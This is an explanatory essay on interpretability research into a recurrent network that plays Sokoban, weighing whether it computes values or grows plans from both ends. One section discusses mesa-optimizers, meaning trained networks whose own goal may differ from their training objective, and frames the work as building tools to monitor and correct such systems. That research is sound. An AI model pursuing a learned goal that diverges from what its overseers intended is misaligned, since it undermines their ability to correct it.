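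Reaching an equilibrium does not by itself distinguish the network from value iteration, which also settles. The Bellman backup stops changing the estimates when every state's value agrees with its neighbours' values. With a discount factor below 1, only one set of values meets this condition, and the backup converges to it from any starting guess. The network has no such guarantee. When directions inhibit each other, there can be several stable outcomes, and the one the network reaches may depend on which path became strong first as well as on how good the plans are.

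### A plan grown from both ends

The second reading comes from research on a separately trained network of the same design. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million moves on boards given as symbols instead of pictures. They wanted to know whether it really planned or only behaved as if it did.

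Most definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require an explicit model of the world, which a model-free agent lacks by definition. Bush and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

In Sokoban, what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, so the researchers expected a plan to take the form of labels on individual squares. They defined two labels. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the next box to leave a square will go, and "agent approach direction" is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. Either label can also be "never". The researchers could assign the correct labels only after the agent had finished a level, because they describe what the agent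 went on to do.

They then trained probes to predict the labels from the activations at a single square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, one for each combination of 32 channels and five possible labels, but it did far better than a probe trained directly on the board. When the researchers drew the predicted labels as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to particular targets, though the plans often had flaws, such as one missing arrow.

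Bush and colleagues watched such plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and concluded that the agent's algorithm strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Ordinary bidirectional search runs one search forward from the start and another backward from the goal until the two meet, which can save a lot of work. If there are three choices at every step and the solution is ten steps long, a forward search may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two searches of five steps each consider 2 × 3⁵ = 486. "Parallelized" means that many pieces of the plan grow at the same time.

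Bush and colleagues say this differs from the planning algorithms commonly used in reinforcement learning. Their example of a conventional planner is MuZero, a DeepMind program that applies Monte Carlo Tree Search to a learned model of the game. The search builds a tree of possible futures from the current position, using estimated values to choose which branches to explore. Value iteration, like the network, works on many squares at once, but its information comes only from rewards.

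One of the best arguments for reading the network as completing a plan comes from the box's position, although Bush and colleagues do not make the argument in these terms. In the simplified value iteration used for the 3×3 grid, moving the box to another corner would leave every value the same, because the values already cover every place the box could be. In the network, pieces of path start at the box itself. This makes sense if the network is working out a route for that particular box, but nothing in value iteration's backup corresponds to it.

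The amount of the board that each method fills in supports the same reading. Value iteration gave every square of the 3×3 grid a value, including squares the box would never visit, while a finished plan needed only four activations. Their sizes would hardly matter as long as they were large enough to keep the route in place and guide the agent along it.

However, the probe results do not count against the first reading. Each label is either a direction or "never", with no numerical value. A probe might predict the same directions from a network that stored accurate Q-values at the squares on its route, since the best direction is the one with the highest Q-value. The probes could find a plan, but they were not designed to test whether the activations behind it also represented how good each move was.

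The second reading also needs some form of evaluation, because Bush and colleagues make it one of their three conditions for planning. As evidence of this, they look for an agent that avoids or improves bad plans. In one of their examples, the agent considers an obvious route, finds it is not feasible and forms a longer one. A network could do this just by detecting that a route was blocked, without estimating any future reward.

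Taufeeque and colleagues accept much of this account. In the published version of their paper, they write that the network implements bidirectional search, as Bush and colleagues had observed qualitatively. They object that the earlier analysis relied mainly on the behaviour of the probes and the agent, whereas they examined the weights. The two papers also share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Taufeeque and colleagues use the plan-completion reading to explain how the network builds a path, and part of the value-passing reading to explain how it keeps or discards one.

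### How the wording changed

The balance between the two readings shifted when the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026:

| Part of the paper | June 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban" | "a mechanistic description of planning in a Sokoban RNN" |
| Abstract | Activations analogous to a value function | Paths, extension kernels and backtracking, with no mention of a value function |
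| Section on how paths win or disappear | "The Valuation Mechanism" | "Pruning Path Segments" |

Taufeeque and colleagues also made their claim about the transition model more modest. In the new abstract, they write that the kernels represent part of a learned transition model, and in the discussion they refer to "some components" of one.

In the discussion, the researchers say that the path activations "bear similarities to an internal value function" and give the arguments about propagation and choice described above. They list two differences from an ordinary Q function. First, the activations do not seem to include a discount or a penalty for each step. The network still tends to choose short paths, because a shorter path usually connects to its target first. The researchers could make it choose a longer path by giving that path a head start. Second, the competition between directions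 is biased, so equal activations do not have equal chances of winning.

The published paper doesn't explain the new wording, and the researchers still use the old term elsewhere. In the slides for their ICLR talk, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the competition between directions under the heading "Value function (plan selection)" and conclude that they can identify "sort of a value function". Even the published discussion lists the differences from a Q function in one paragraph, then refers to the network's "learned value function" without qualification in the next.

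### Why the researchers care about a value function

The paragraph with the unqualified phrase is about mesa-optimizers. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Training a neural network is a form of optimization, because an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve a score. If the trained network also searches for ways to achieve something, it is a second optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that the network's own goal is a desirable one.

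In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They hope that knowing the goal directly would let people monitor and correct a system that has learned the wrong one. The Sokoban network is convenient to practise on because it is small, with about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a language model that researchers often study in this kind of work.

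Members of the team called the network a mesa-optimizer before they had identified its path channels. In an earlier forum post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, they announced that they had replicated the mesa-optimizer found by Guez and colleagues. They offered the network as a "model organism" for research on inner alignment, much as biologists study fruit flies and mice to learn about other species. Their evidence in the post was behavioural, since it consisted of the network's gain from extra computation.

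In the published paper, Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that their work shows agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing the network's planning process and its learned value function. They contrast their network with a 2023 proposal by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input and so optimize an objective of their own. Taufeeque and colleagues do not consider such regression agentic behaviour.

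The researchers' claim needs some form of the first reading. In their slides, they define an optimizer as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best according to some criterion. Search from both ends explains how the network could consider many plans, but saying what it optimizes also requires finding the criterion. The researchers' candidate is the path activations.

The criterion can be simpler than a detailed estimate of reward. An earlier FAR.AI project that led to the Sokoban work studied a recurrent convolutional network that finds its way through mazes without loops. According to *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, the network fills the maze from its ends with positive or negative activation. A junction becomes positive if anything positive reaches it and negative if everything that reaches it is negative, which amounts to taking the maximum over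 two possible values. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to teach much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

The Sokoban network is more interesting partly because it appears to choose plans by a criterion that differs from its training reward. Training gave a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues say that the values in the path channels do not capture plan length at all. They call this difference benign. It would not exist if the activations were exact Q-values. The argument therefore requires only that the activations resemble a value function closely enough to rank plans, not that they match the values value iteration would compute.

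This difference could also have a less dramatic explanation. Choosing the first path that connects usually finds a short path with little computation. To separate the two criteria, the researchers placed partly finished paths in the network's hidden state, a situation that ordinary play might never produce. The experiment fits both the view that the network has a slightly different goal from the one it was trained on and the view that it pursues the same goal by an imperfect method.

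The network also has a value function in the ordinary reinforcement learning sense, a single estimate of future reward that it outputs alongside its move. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, though they present no test of this. If they are right, the plan as a whole contains information about length even though no single activation does. But nothing in the proposed mechanism uses the estimate to choose between paths.

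### Where the readings part

Many algorithms both search and compute values. A*, for example, stores a cost for every square it reaches and keeps track of the route that led there. Asking whether the network searches or computes values therefore can't separate the two readings, but they differ on four more specific points. The network could match one reading on some of these points and the other on the rest.

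| Point | If the network passes values | If the network completes a plan |
|---|---|---|
| What an activation measures | How much reward to expect after that push, or at least how it ranks against other pushes | Whether the push belongs to a route that the network has found so far |
| How one direction wins | The push with the best estimate wins, even if a rival route was complete earlier | A route that connects early can shut out a better one that is still growing |
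| How a failure is undone | Estimates fall at squares that lead to the failure, and better alternatives come out ahead | The network erases the failed piece of path, and another piece grows in its place |
| Where propagation starts and what it covers | It starts from rewards and covers every square | It starts from boxes and targets and covers possible routes between them |

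## Does a path activation measure value?

Path activations vary in strength, so the "right" channel can be weakly active at one square and strongly active at another. A map of the plan would only need to mark which pushes belong to it, so the differences in strength could measure how good each push is.

To measure value in the sense used in value iteration, path activations would have to rank the possible pushes by the reward that follows them. Each step with a penalty would have to lower the activation, so that the first push of a long route had a lower activation than the first push of a short one. The activations would also need a common scale across the board, because the Bellman backup calculates each square's value from those of its neighbours.

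Suppose a level has one box, $n$ pushes from its target, and ignore the agent's walks between pushes. Under the network's training rewards, the last push earns 11 points (1 for the box and 10 for finishing the level), and each push costs 0.1. With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.97$, the value of the position is

$$V_n = 11\,\gamma^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the discounted reward and the second is the sum of the discounted penalties. A route of 7 pushes has a value of about 8.5 and a route of 13 pushes about 6.5. Each value can also be computed from the next one along the route, since $V_n = \gamma V_{n-1} - 0.1$.

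Path activations can't equal these numbers, because an activation is the product of two quantities between −1 and 1 and can never reach 8.5. An activation could still be the value squashed into that range by an increasing function. The weaker claim worth testing is therefore that pushes with higher values have higher activations.

### The longer-path experiment

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box could reach its target by two routes. The left route was 13 squares long and the right route was 7. In normal play, the network grows both routes from their ends and completes the shorter one first. The researchers removed the shorter route's advantage by writing both routes into the network's starting hidden state, leaving out only the last two squares of each.

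The network extended both routes to the target. The longer one arrived with the higher activation, and the competition between directions then deleted the shorter one. The researchers repeated the test with three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, and this time the shorter route won:

| Missing from the 13-square route | Missing from the 7-square route | Route the network kept | Route with the higher value |
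|---|---|---|---|
| 2 squares | 2 squares | 13 squares | 7 squares |
| 3 squares | 2 squares | 7 squares | 7 squares |

The values of the two routes were the same in both tests, so values cannot explain why one missing square reversed the choice. The researchers take this as evidence that the path channels do not store a path's length. They think the network prefers whichever valid plan is closer to completion, which in normal play is usually the shorter one.

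The first test also shows that connecting first does not fully determine which route wins. Both routes had two squares to go, and the one with the stronger activation won. The researchers attribute its strength to the linear extension kernels, which have larger weights than the turn kernels. A route can therefore win by connecting earlier or by having more activation when it connects, and neither depends directly on the route's total length.

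In value iteration, the starting state would not make this difference, because the backups would gradually correct any estimates that wrongly favoured the 13-square route.

The evidence comes from only one level and two starting states. The researchers counted squares, while the reward depends on the agent's moves. Each turn in a box's route adds at least two moves, because the agent has to walk around to another side of the box. The longer route would need at least three fewer turns than the shorter one to make up for its six extra squares. The researchers also supplied most of each route themselves. In play, the kernels have to carry activation along the whole route, and it may weaken on the way. The experiment could not detect a preference for short routes that arises from this weakening.

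An experiment in the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. On a nearly empty level, they used their box probe to edit the activations during the first four steps, and the agent followed the roundabout route they chose. When they stopped editing at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route. They report that the network usually forms a better plan once such edits stop.

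A system that computed values would behave like this, but so would one that had kept its original plan. The researchers edited only the square where the box stood, and they suggest that the activations at other squares still contained contradictory information. But in the longer-path experiment, the edits covered nearly all of both routes. The two results are compatible if a route needs support along most of its length to survive.

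### Order of arrival

The network's tendency toward short routes resembles breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outward from a starting point one step at a time. If all steps count equally, the first route this method finds to any place is a shortest one, so it doesn't need to add up the length of each route.

If a path grows by one square at each end per update, a 7-square path connects after about four updates and a 13-square path after about seven. Longer paths take more updates to connect and have a lower value $V_n$, so the first path to connect is also the one with the highest value. This is true for any discount factor and any fixed step penalty, as long as the target's reward is positive.

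Both rules therefore choose the shorter of two routes in ordinary play, so we can't determine which one the network uses by watching it play. They also get the same reward in training, and keeping the first path to connect is easier to carry out with small local kernels than calculating every path's value. The two rules lead to different choices when some squares carry a larger penalty than others, or when someone interferes with the timing, as the researchers did.

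Sokoban has one built-in penalty of this unequal kind, because the agent has to walk around the box each time the box changes direction. If a box has to move three squares right and three squares down across open floor, every shortest route takes six pushes. A route with one turn takes the agent eight moves in all, while a staircase with five turns takes 16. Value iteration over the box's position alone would give the two routes the same value. If the state also included the agent's position, the staircase would be worth about 0.8 less before discounting.

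The network's kernels favour the route with one turn, because straight extension is stronger than turning. Here the activations reflect the real reward better than a grid of values for the box alone. But the same preference for straight lines helped the 13-square route beat the 7-square one. The kernel weights may roughly penalise turns, but they do not add up the total penalty for a route.

Rewards also do little to explain why shifting the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan. Over open floor, the shift changes the length of any solution by at most one move, so exact values would change the choice between two plans only if their lengths differed by at most two moves.

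### What the strength of an activation predicts

Comparing a channel's activations between squares does help predict future pushes. AUC measures how well a single channel does this. For a "right" channel, it is the probability that a square from which a box will later go right has a higher activation than a square from which it won't. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The short-term box channels, which cover moves within about 10 steps, score above 95%, and the long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead, reach similar scores.

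These scores show that a push is more likely to happen when its activation is higher. They do not show that the push is more rewarding, because the test only separates squares on the eventual route from squares off it. Activations could pass this test by measuring either the network's commitment to a push or the push's value, since a good agent usually makes the valuable pushes.

The division into short-term and long-term channels is another problem for interpreting activations as values. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the later push in a long-term channel. Once the earlier push has happened, the later one also appears in a short-term channel, where the activation rises sharply even though the push is worth almost the same as it was one step before. The activation in any one channel therefore depends partly on when the push is due.

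### Decay with distance

The best evidence that activations might behave like values comes from running the network on large boards. The trained network accepts only 10×10 boards, because the fully connected part that produces its moves has a fixed size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer's hidden state, and ran the same recurrent layers on larger boards. The probe agreed with the original output on 77.9% of moves in medium levels.

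The researchers then designed zig-zag levels, in which the agent takes boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is easy to see but long, and adding lanes makes it longer. The network solved all these levels up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed at 16×16 and above. On the larger boards, the agent pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the route. Extra computation before the first move did not help, so a lack of planning time was not the only problem.

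The 2025 paper attributes the failure to fading activations. On a 40×40 board, the sum of the box-movement activations shrank as the plan got longer, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

This fading resembles discounting. Suppose each square on a path settles at a fraction $w$ of the previous square's activation. A square $n$ steps from the start of the path then has $w^n$ times the starting activation. In value iteration without step penalties, a square $n$ steps before the reward has a value of $\gamma^n$ times the reward, so $w$ corresponds to the discount factor $\gamma$. If the network worked like this, a long route would reach the box with less activation than a short one, and the activation's strength would indicate the route's length after all.

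The activation decays too quickly to fit discounting well. A discount factor of 0.97 leaves 63% of a reward's value after 15 steps, but the network's plan had largely disappeared by that distance. The researchers attribute the decay to the training levels, whose small boards required the kernels to carry activation only over short distances.

The direction of the decay is a bigger problem. Values fall with distance from the target, but the network also extends paths forward from the box. If activation weakens as it travels, activations on those squares should be highest near the box and fall towards the target, where values are highest.

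Small numbers also have different effects in the two procedures. Value iteration can compare 0.003 with 0.002 as easily as it compares 3 with 2, so a distant reward still determines the best move. In the network, an activation that weak can be outweighed by the constant terms in the gates and the inputs from dozens of other channels, and can become too small to extend the path.

### Weight steering

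The researchers found a way to reduce the decay without training the network again. They multiplied the kernels that connect hidden channels to hidden channels (the sets $B$ and $C$) by 1.2. This made the plans reach much further:

| Level | Original network | Kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zig-zag | Solved up to 15×15 | Solved up to 25×25 |
| "Backtrack" level, which contains a dead end | Solved at 20×20, failed at 30×30 and 40×40 | Solved up to 40×40 |

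The small probe that chose the moves may have caused some errors on large boards, but it was not the main obstacle, because strengthening the recurrent kernels was enough to solve the levels.

The main text of the published paper gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2. The appendix also shows a network steered by 1.4 failing on a 40×40 board. Its plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, and the activations elsewhere changed randomly at every step. The factor of 1.2 is probably right, since the appendix includes pictures of the plan at 1.2 as the agent works through the level.

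A simple model shows why 1.2 might help while 1.4 does harm. It is not from the paper, and it treats the network as if each square just multiplied its neighbour's activation by a constant. Suppose the original network passes on 82% of an activation per square, which leaves about 5% after 15 squares:

| Case | Passed on per square | Left after 15 squares | Left after 30 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
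| Original network | 0.82 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 0.98 | 79% | 62% |
| Multiplied by 1.4 | 1.15 | Grows until the gates cap it | Grows until the gates cap it |
| Discount factor of 0.97 | 0.97 | 63% | 40% |

At 1.2 the activations still decay slowly, which fits the researchers' observation that the steered network fails on much larger levels because its activations fade. At 1.4 every fragment of path strengthens itself as it spreads, so the network can no longer get rid of wrong ones. The real network is more complicated, since its gates multiply and squash their inputs. The model also suggests that the kernels alone control the decay, but steering only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than steering all of $B$ and $C$, so other channels seem to help keep a plan going.

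In value iteration, the discount factor is part of the problem's definition because it sets how much the agent should care about delay. Changing it can change which plan is best. The steering experiment changed how far a plan could reach, on levels where the difficulty was finding a complete route. If the decay worked as a discount, the steered network should become more likely to choose a long route over a short one, but the experiment did not test this.

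### The trained value output

The network outputs an estimate of future reward alongside its move, and training explicitly shaped this estimate to measure value by comparing it with the rewards that follow. The path activations have no such target, but the value output takes its input from the same recurrent layers as the output that chooses moves, so training also encouraged those layers to hold information from which the value could be computed. Some relation between path activations and reward would therefore be unsurprising, even if no single activation measured value.

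In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the value output from the network's activations. They gave the probes different amounts of information and measured how much of the variation in the output each probe explained. The ranges come from the different layers:

| Input to the probe | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Every square on the board | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
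| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

Probes on the averages work almost as well as probes on the whole board, although the averages contain no information about where anything is. The researchers therefore thought it likely that these probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues applied the same idea to the value output.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. Without discounting, a level with $k$ boxes left to place and $N$ steps left to play has a value of $10 + k - 0.1N$, provided no box comes off a target. With four boxes left, a 30-step solution has a value of 11 and a 50-step solution has a value of 9. The number of active squares would be a good estimate of $N$, although it could be too low when the agent crosses the same square more than once.

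However, the explanation is still a conjecture. The averages also include channels that mark targets and boxes, and a position with fewer boxes left to place usually has fewer steps left. A probe could therefore predict the value output well without counting path squares. The researchers did not add or remove active squares to see whether the value output changed by the expected amount.

The scores for single squares don't show that each square stores its own value, because every square in a position had the same label, the value of the whole board. A single square can carry some information about the whole board because the network sends channel averages to every square between ticks. The researchers also looked for signs that the probe gave different values to different plans and found none. They concluded at the time, with low confidence, that the network does not work out several plans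 and then choose the one with the highest predicted value.

If the value output does count active squares, the network would form its plan first and derive a value from it, whereas value iteration finds the values first and derives a plan from them. In the longer-path experiment, on a 10×10 board with only that box left to place, an accurate value output would then fall from about 8.5 to about 6.5 if the network switched from the 7-square route to the 13-square one, but the lower estimate would not make the network switch back.

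## Choosing between conflicting plans: inhibition and the maximum

The network could choose between path activations the way value iteration chooses between values, even if the activations do not measure value. Most levels have squares from which a box could sensibly go in more than one direction. At such a square, the Bellman backup takes the largest Q-value among the possible pushes. In the Sokoban network, the path channels for different directions suppress one another until only one is active.

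### The largest number and the best push

The maximum is the largest score among several options, and the argmax is the option that has it. At the box's square on the 3×3 grid, the Q-values settled at 0.6 for "right" and "down" and 0.5 for "up" and "left". The maximum is therefore 0.6, and "right" and "down" tie for the argmax.

The Bellman backup uses only the maximum. The update to a neighbouring square uses this square's value, 0.6, but not which push achieves it. The agent chooses directions only after value iteration has finished, by taking the argmax over the final estimates.

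Tamar and colleagues built this division into their value iteration network. In their grid-world experiments, the network finishes all its backups, then passes the Q-values at the agent's own square to a fully connected layer that outputs probabilities for the moves. It therefore chooses a direction only at that square.

The Sokoban network has to settle on a direction at many squares while it is still planning. Its kernels extend each direction separately, so two active directions at one square would extend two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that a plan spread over many squares can become inconsistent, and they credit competition between directions with suppressing these inconsistencies.

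Value iteration doesn't have this problem, because an agent can break ties however it likes. On the 3×3 grid, "right" and "down" tie at four squares (A, B, D and E), but either push brings the box one move closer to the target, so the box still arrives in four moves. In path channels, a finished route is active only on its own squares. If the network picks "down" at A but the rest of the active plan runs through B, the box lands on D, where there is no plan for it.

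### How the directions compete

Competing directions inhibit each other through 3×3 kernels, which the network also uses to extend paths. The weights involved connect activations at the same square, so they sit in the middle of the kernel once the channels' shifts are corrected. On average, each short-term box channel increases its own activation and reduces that of the channels for the other directions. The most active direction lowers the others by more than they lower it, so the gap widens at each update.

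The turn kernel from "right" to "down" had two positive weights away from its centre. Adding the inhibition gives this idealised kernel, with $u$ and $v$ both positive:

$$\text{"right" to "down": } \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ v&-u&0\\ 0&v&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new weight makes "right" at a square inhibit "down" at the same square. One connection can therefore propose a turn and stop a square from keeping both directions, although the real network has several channels per direction and may use different channels for these two functions.

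The competition is visible in the level with two equally good routes around a rectangle, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. At the second tick, the "down" and "right" channels had similar activations at the box's square. By the sixth tick, the last of the second move, the network had settled on "down" there. The kernels kept extending paths for two more ticks after this choice.

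To check that inhibition made the losing route disappear, Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. This is stronger evidence than the pattern in the weights alone, because it links the disappearance to particular weights, but it comes from one network, one level and one pair of directions. Setting a whole kernel to zero also removes its turn weights, which seems to have done little harm here, perhaps because the encoder had already marked parts of both routes.

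Inhibition also acts between the plan and the agent's move. The agent-movement channels for one direction contribute negatively to the next-action channels for all the others. A different conflict arises when a box could go down either of two parallel lanes. Every square in both lanes has the same direction, so no directions compete at any single square. The kernels that copy box-down activation into an agent-down channel have weights of the opposite sign at their lower corners. Taufeeque and colleagues think these weights help to pick a single lane.

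### The tie on the 3×3 grid

Once the backup returns 0.6 for the box's square, value iteration is finished with that square and does not have to break the tie between "right" and "down".

Two path activations can be tied as well, but the tie is unstable. Suppose "right" and "down" both start at 0.6 at the box's square. At each update, an activation becomes 1.2 times itself, minus 0.4 times its rival, plus a steady 0.12 from the picture, clipped to the range 0 to 1. These weights are invented, because the averages that the researchers report for the kernels leave out the effect of the gates. An exact tie then stays where it is:

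$$1.2 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.6.$$

Any difference between the two grows by a factor of 1.6 at each update, so the slightest disturbance is enough to produce a winner. The real network also has a built-in disturbance. The channels' weights on themselves differ between directions, and on the level with two equal routes the "down" channel's was larger than the "right" channel's. Raising the "down" weight in the example from 1.2 to 1.25 gives:

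| Update | "Down" | "Right" | Maximum in value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.6 |

The competition selects a push, a step that value iteration leaves to the agent, but it does not preserve the number that value iteration computes. The activation for "down" ends at 1 because it cannot go any higher, and it would end there from many other starting points.

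The same rule resolves the conflict that the extension kernels left at square B in the earlier example. After one update, "right" had an activation of 0.8 from straight extension and "down" had 0.3 from a turn. If we ignore further extension, two more updates with inhibition raise "right" to 1 and reduce "down" to 0. This removes the zigzag route through the middle of the grid, even though it is as short as the route that remains.

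### What makes a direction win

The bias towards "down" can overcome a small lead for "right" as well as break ties. If "right" starts at 0.62 and "down" at 0.60 in the example, "right" still leads after the first update, by 0.624 to 0.622. After the second, "down" leads by 0.648 to 0.620 and goes on to win. A true maximum would keep 0.62, and an argmax would pick "right". If "right" starts with a larger lead, such as 0.70 to 0.60, it wins.

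Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this bias between directions in the real network. It has no basis in the game, because the rules of Sokoban are the same in all four directions, but it does keep the network from getting stuck between two equal plans. An agent using value iteration also needs a rule for ties, but it can apply that rule only to exact ties.

The strength of the extension kernels matters more in some cases. On a 20×20 level, the researchers followed the plan as it grew backward from the target and reached a fork, where it could continue straight or turn. The linear kernel activated the "down" channel and the turn kernel activated the "right" channel. "Down" was much stronger because linear kernels have larger weights, and the researchers say this is why it won the competition. The straight branch was a dead end, and the correct route required the turn.

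Value iteration would have given values to both branches at this fork, because value spreads from a square to every neighbour from which a push can reach it. The Bellman backup chooses among the pushes out of a square, not among the ways a box might have arrived there. A backward search that commits to one branch therefore makes an additional choice, before any information is available about what lies along that branch.

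Timing can also decide the outcome. In the longer-path experiment, one missing square reversed the result. An activation's size when the plans compete depends on how strongly the kernels carried it there, how long it has been growing, and the direction's own bias.

### Two boxes on one square

When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the plan needs both of the conflicting pushes, so a competition that deleted one of them would ruin it.

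Long-term channels solve this problem because the winner-takes-all kernels connect only the short-term channels. A later push can wait in a long-term channel without being suppressed by the earlier one. The researchers' labels divide the 20 box-movement channels as follows:

| Direction | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | 3 |
| Left | 4 | 1 |
| Right | 4 | 2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the channels' activations over squares where a box first left in a direction other than down and a box later went down. The long-term "down" channels were active well before the first push, while the short-term ones were active only after it. They repeated the measurement for every direction, and the long-term activation fell after the first push in all cases except "up".

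The researchers then traced the transfer for one short-term "down" channel in the second layer by separating the inputs to its gates. A long-term "down" channel in the first layer supports it through the $o$ gate at every step. While the earlier push is pending, a short-term "right" channel sends a large negative input to the short-term "down" channel's $j$ gate, which shuts the gate. Once the agent has made the push, the "right" activation disappears and the $j$ gate opens.

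With the made-up numbers from the section on kernels, where $i$ and $o$ receive an input of 1 and $j$ receives 2, the activation is 0.45. Suppose the pending "right" push adds −5 to the input of $j$. Then

$$j = \sigma(-3) \approx 0.05, \qquad h \approx 0.76 \times \tanh(0.76 \times 0.05) \approx 0.03.$$

The support from the long-term channel has not changed, but almost none of it reaches $h$. Once the −5 is gone, $h$ returns to 0.45 without any new planning.

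This cannot fully explain winner-takes-all, because the researchers also write that negative activations in short-term channels contribute to it, and a closed $j$ gate only brings an activation close to zero. The trace also explains how the network delays a later push, but not how it determines which push comes first.

The network also separates the agent's own next move from its later ones. One long-term channel marks moves to the right that the agent will make much later. It subtracts from the next-action channel for "right", which stops the network from making a distant move too early.

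The maximum in value iteration does not make one push wait for the other in this way. When value iteration runs over whole positions, the two pushes occur in different positions, so the maximum never compares them. On a grid with one value per square, the backup would return the larger of the two Q-values and would not record that the other push was also needed.

### Two boxes with one target

Boxes can also conflict over targets. Bush and colleagues describe five episodes, on levels they built by hand, in which their probes showed two boxes heading for the same target. In each case, the plan later changed to send one of them elsewhere.

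In one level, the network's plan during the first three ticks took both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target. The upper-left box could reach no other target, so putting the lower-left box there would have made the level unsolvable. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the network replaced the lower-left box's route with one to a target at the top. In another level, the network connected the box that had to change targets to a piece of plan that already led to a free one.

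Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent predicts the consequences of its plans, and in particular has learned that a box on a target keeps other boxes off it. The examples are suggestive, but they were chosen to illustrate the behaviour, so they don't show how often the network resolves such conflicts correctly. The probes show only that the arrows changed, which several mechanisms could explain.

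Winner-takes-all, as described so far, could not produce this reassignment alone, because it acts between different directions at the same square. Two boxes that approach a target from opposite sides may share no square before the target, in which case their pushes don't compete. Boxes that approach from the same side share the last few squares, but they cross them in the same direction, so there is no inhibition there either. The competition could still take place at the square of the box that has two possible targets, if its routes to them begin in different directions. Something would first have to weaken the route to the contested target. One of the entity channels marks unsolved boxes and targets, which is the kind of information this would require, but its role in reassignment is a guess.

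A grid of values for each box has the same difficulty. Suppose box 1 is 2 pushes from target X and 5 from target Y, while box 2 is 3 pushes from X and 10 from Y. If value iteration runs for each box separately, both boxes head for X. Taken together, the best plan gives X to box 2, even though box 1 is closer to it:

| Pairing | Pushes |
|---|---|
| Box 1 to X, box 2 to Y | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Box 1 to Y, box 2 to X | 5 + 3 = 8 |

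Value iteration over whole positions would find the better pairing, because it gives each arrangement of the two boxes a separate value. With a penalty of 0.1 per push, and ignoring the agent's walks, the better pairing has a return 0.4 higher before discounting. Four boxes and four targets can be paired in 24 ways.

In the clearest examples from Bush and colleagues, the original pairing could not work, so the network might correct the plan by detecting that a box has no route left. To choose the 8-push pairing over the 12-push one, it would have to compare the total number of pushes in two workable plans, and these episodes do not test that.

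### Is inhibition an approximate maximum?

Someone who thinks the network runs a form of value iteration could reply that a neural network need not compute a maximum exactly. Researchers often replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, such as

$$\tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ brings the result closer to the true maximum. For the four Q-values at the box's square and $\tau = 0.02$, it gives about 0.61 instead of 0.60. Value iteration with this formula is still recognisably value iteration. If inhibition is another rough way of finding the largest of four numbers, the reply goes, it should count as well.

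The reply has some merit. If a circuit silences the losing directions and leaves the winner's activation unchanged, it computes both the maximum and the argmax, because the four activations then sum to the largest one and only the winning direction is still active. The network also has channels that could store this merged value. The researchers label one of the combined path channels as active for all upcoming box moves, whatever their direction. If the winner's activation passed into such a channel, which then fed the directional channels of neighbouring squares, the result would closely resemble the Bellman backup.

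But the mechanism does not preserve the winning direction's original value. Taufeeque and colleagues say that it strengthens the strongest direction as well as inhibiting the weaker ones. In the example, a push that won narrowly and a push that won easily both ended at 1, so the difference between them could not have affected squares further along the path. The researchers say that the kernels approximate an argmax. They also describe extension as running between the directional channels, so the chosen direction travels along the path rather than a merged value.

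The smooth formula also doesn't explain the bias toward pushing down, because it treats all four directions alike. With four actions, its error is at most $\tau \log 4$, or about 0.03 for $\tau = 0.02$. The bias might still fit an exact argmax over slightly altered Q-values, if pushing down carried a small extra reward. The effect of a head start can't be explained this way, because the reward for a route does not depend on how much of it the network had already drawn when the routes met.

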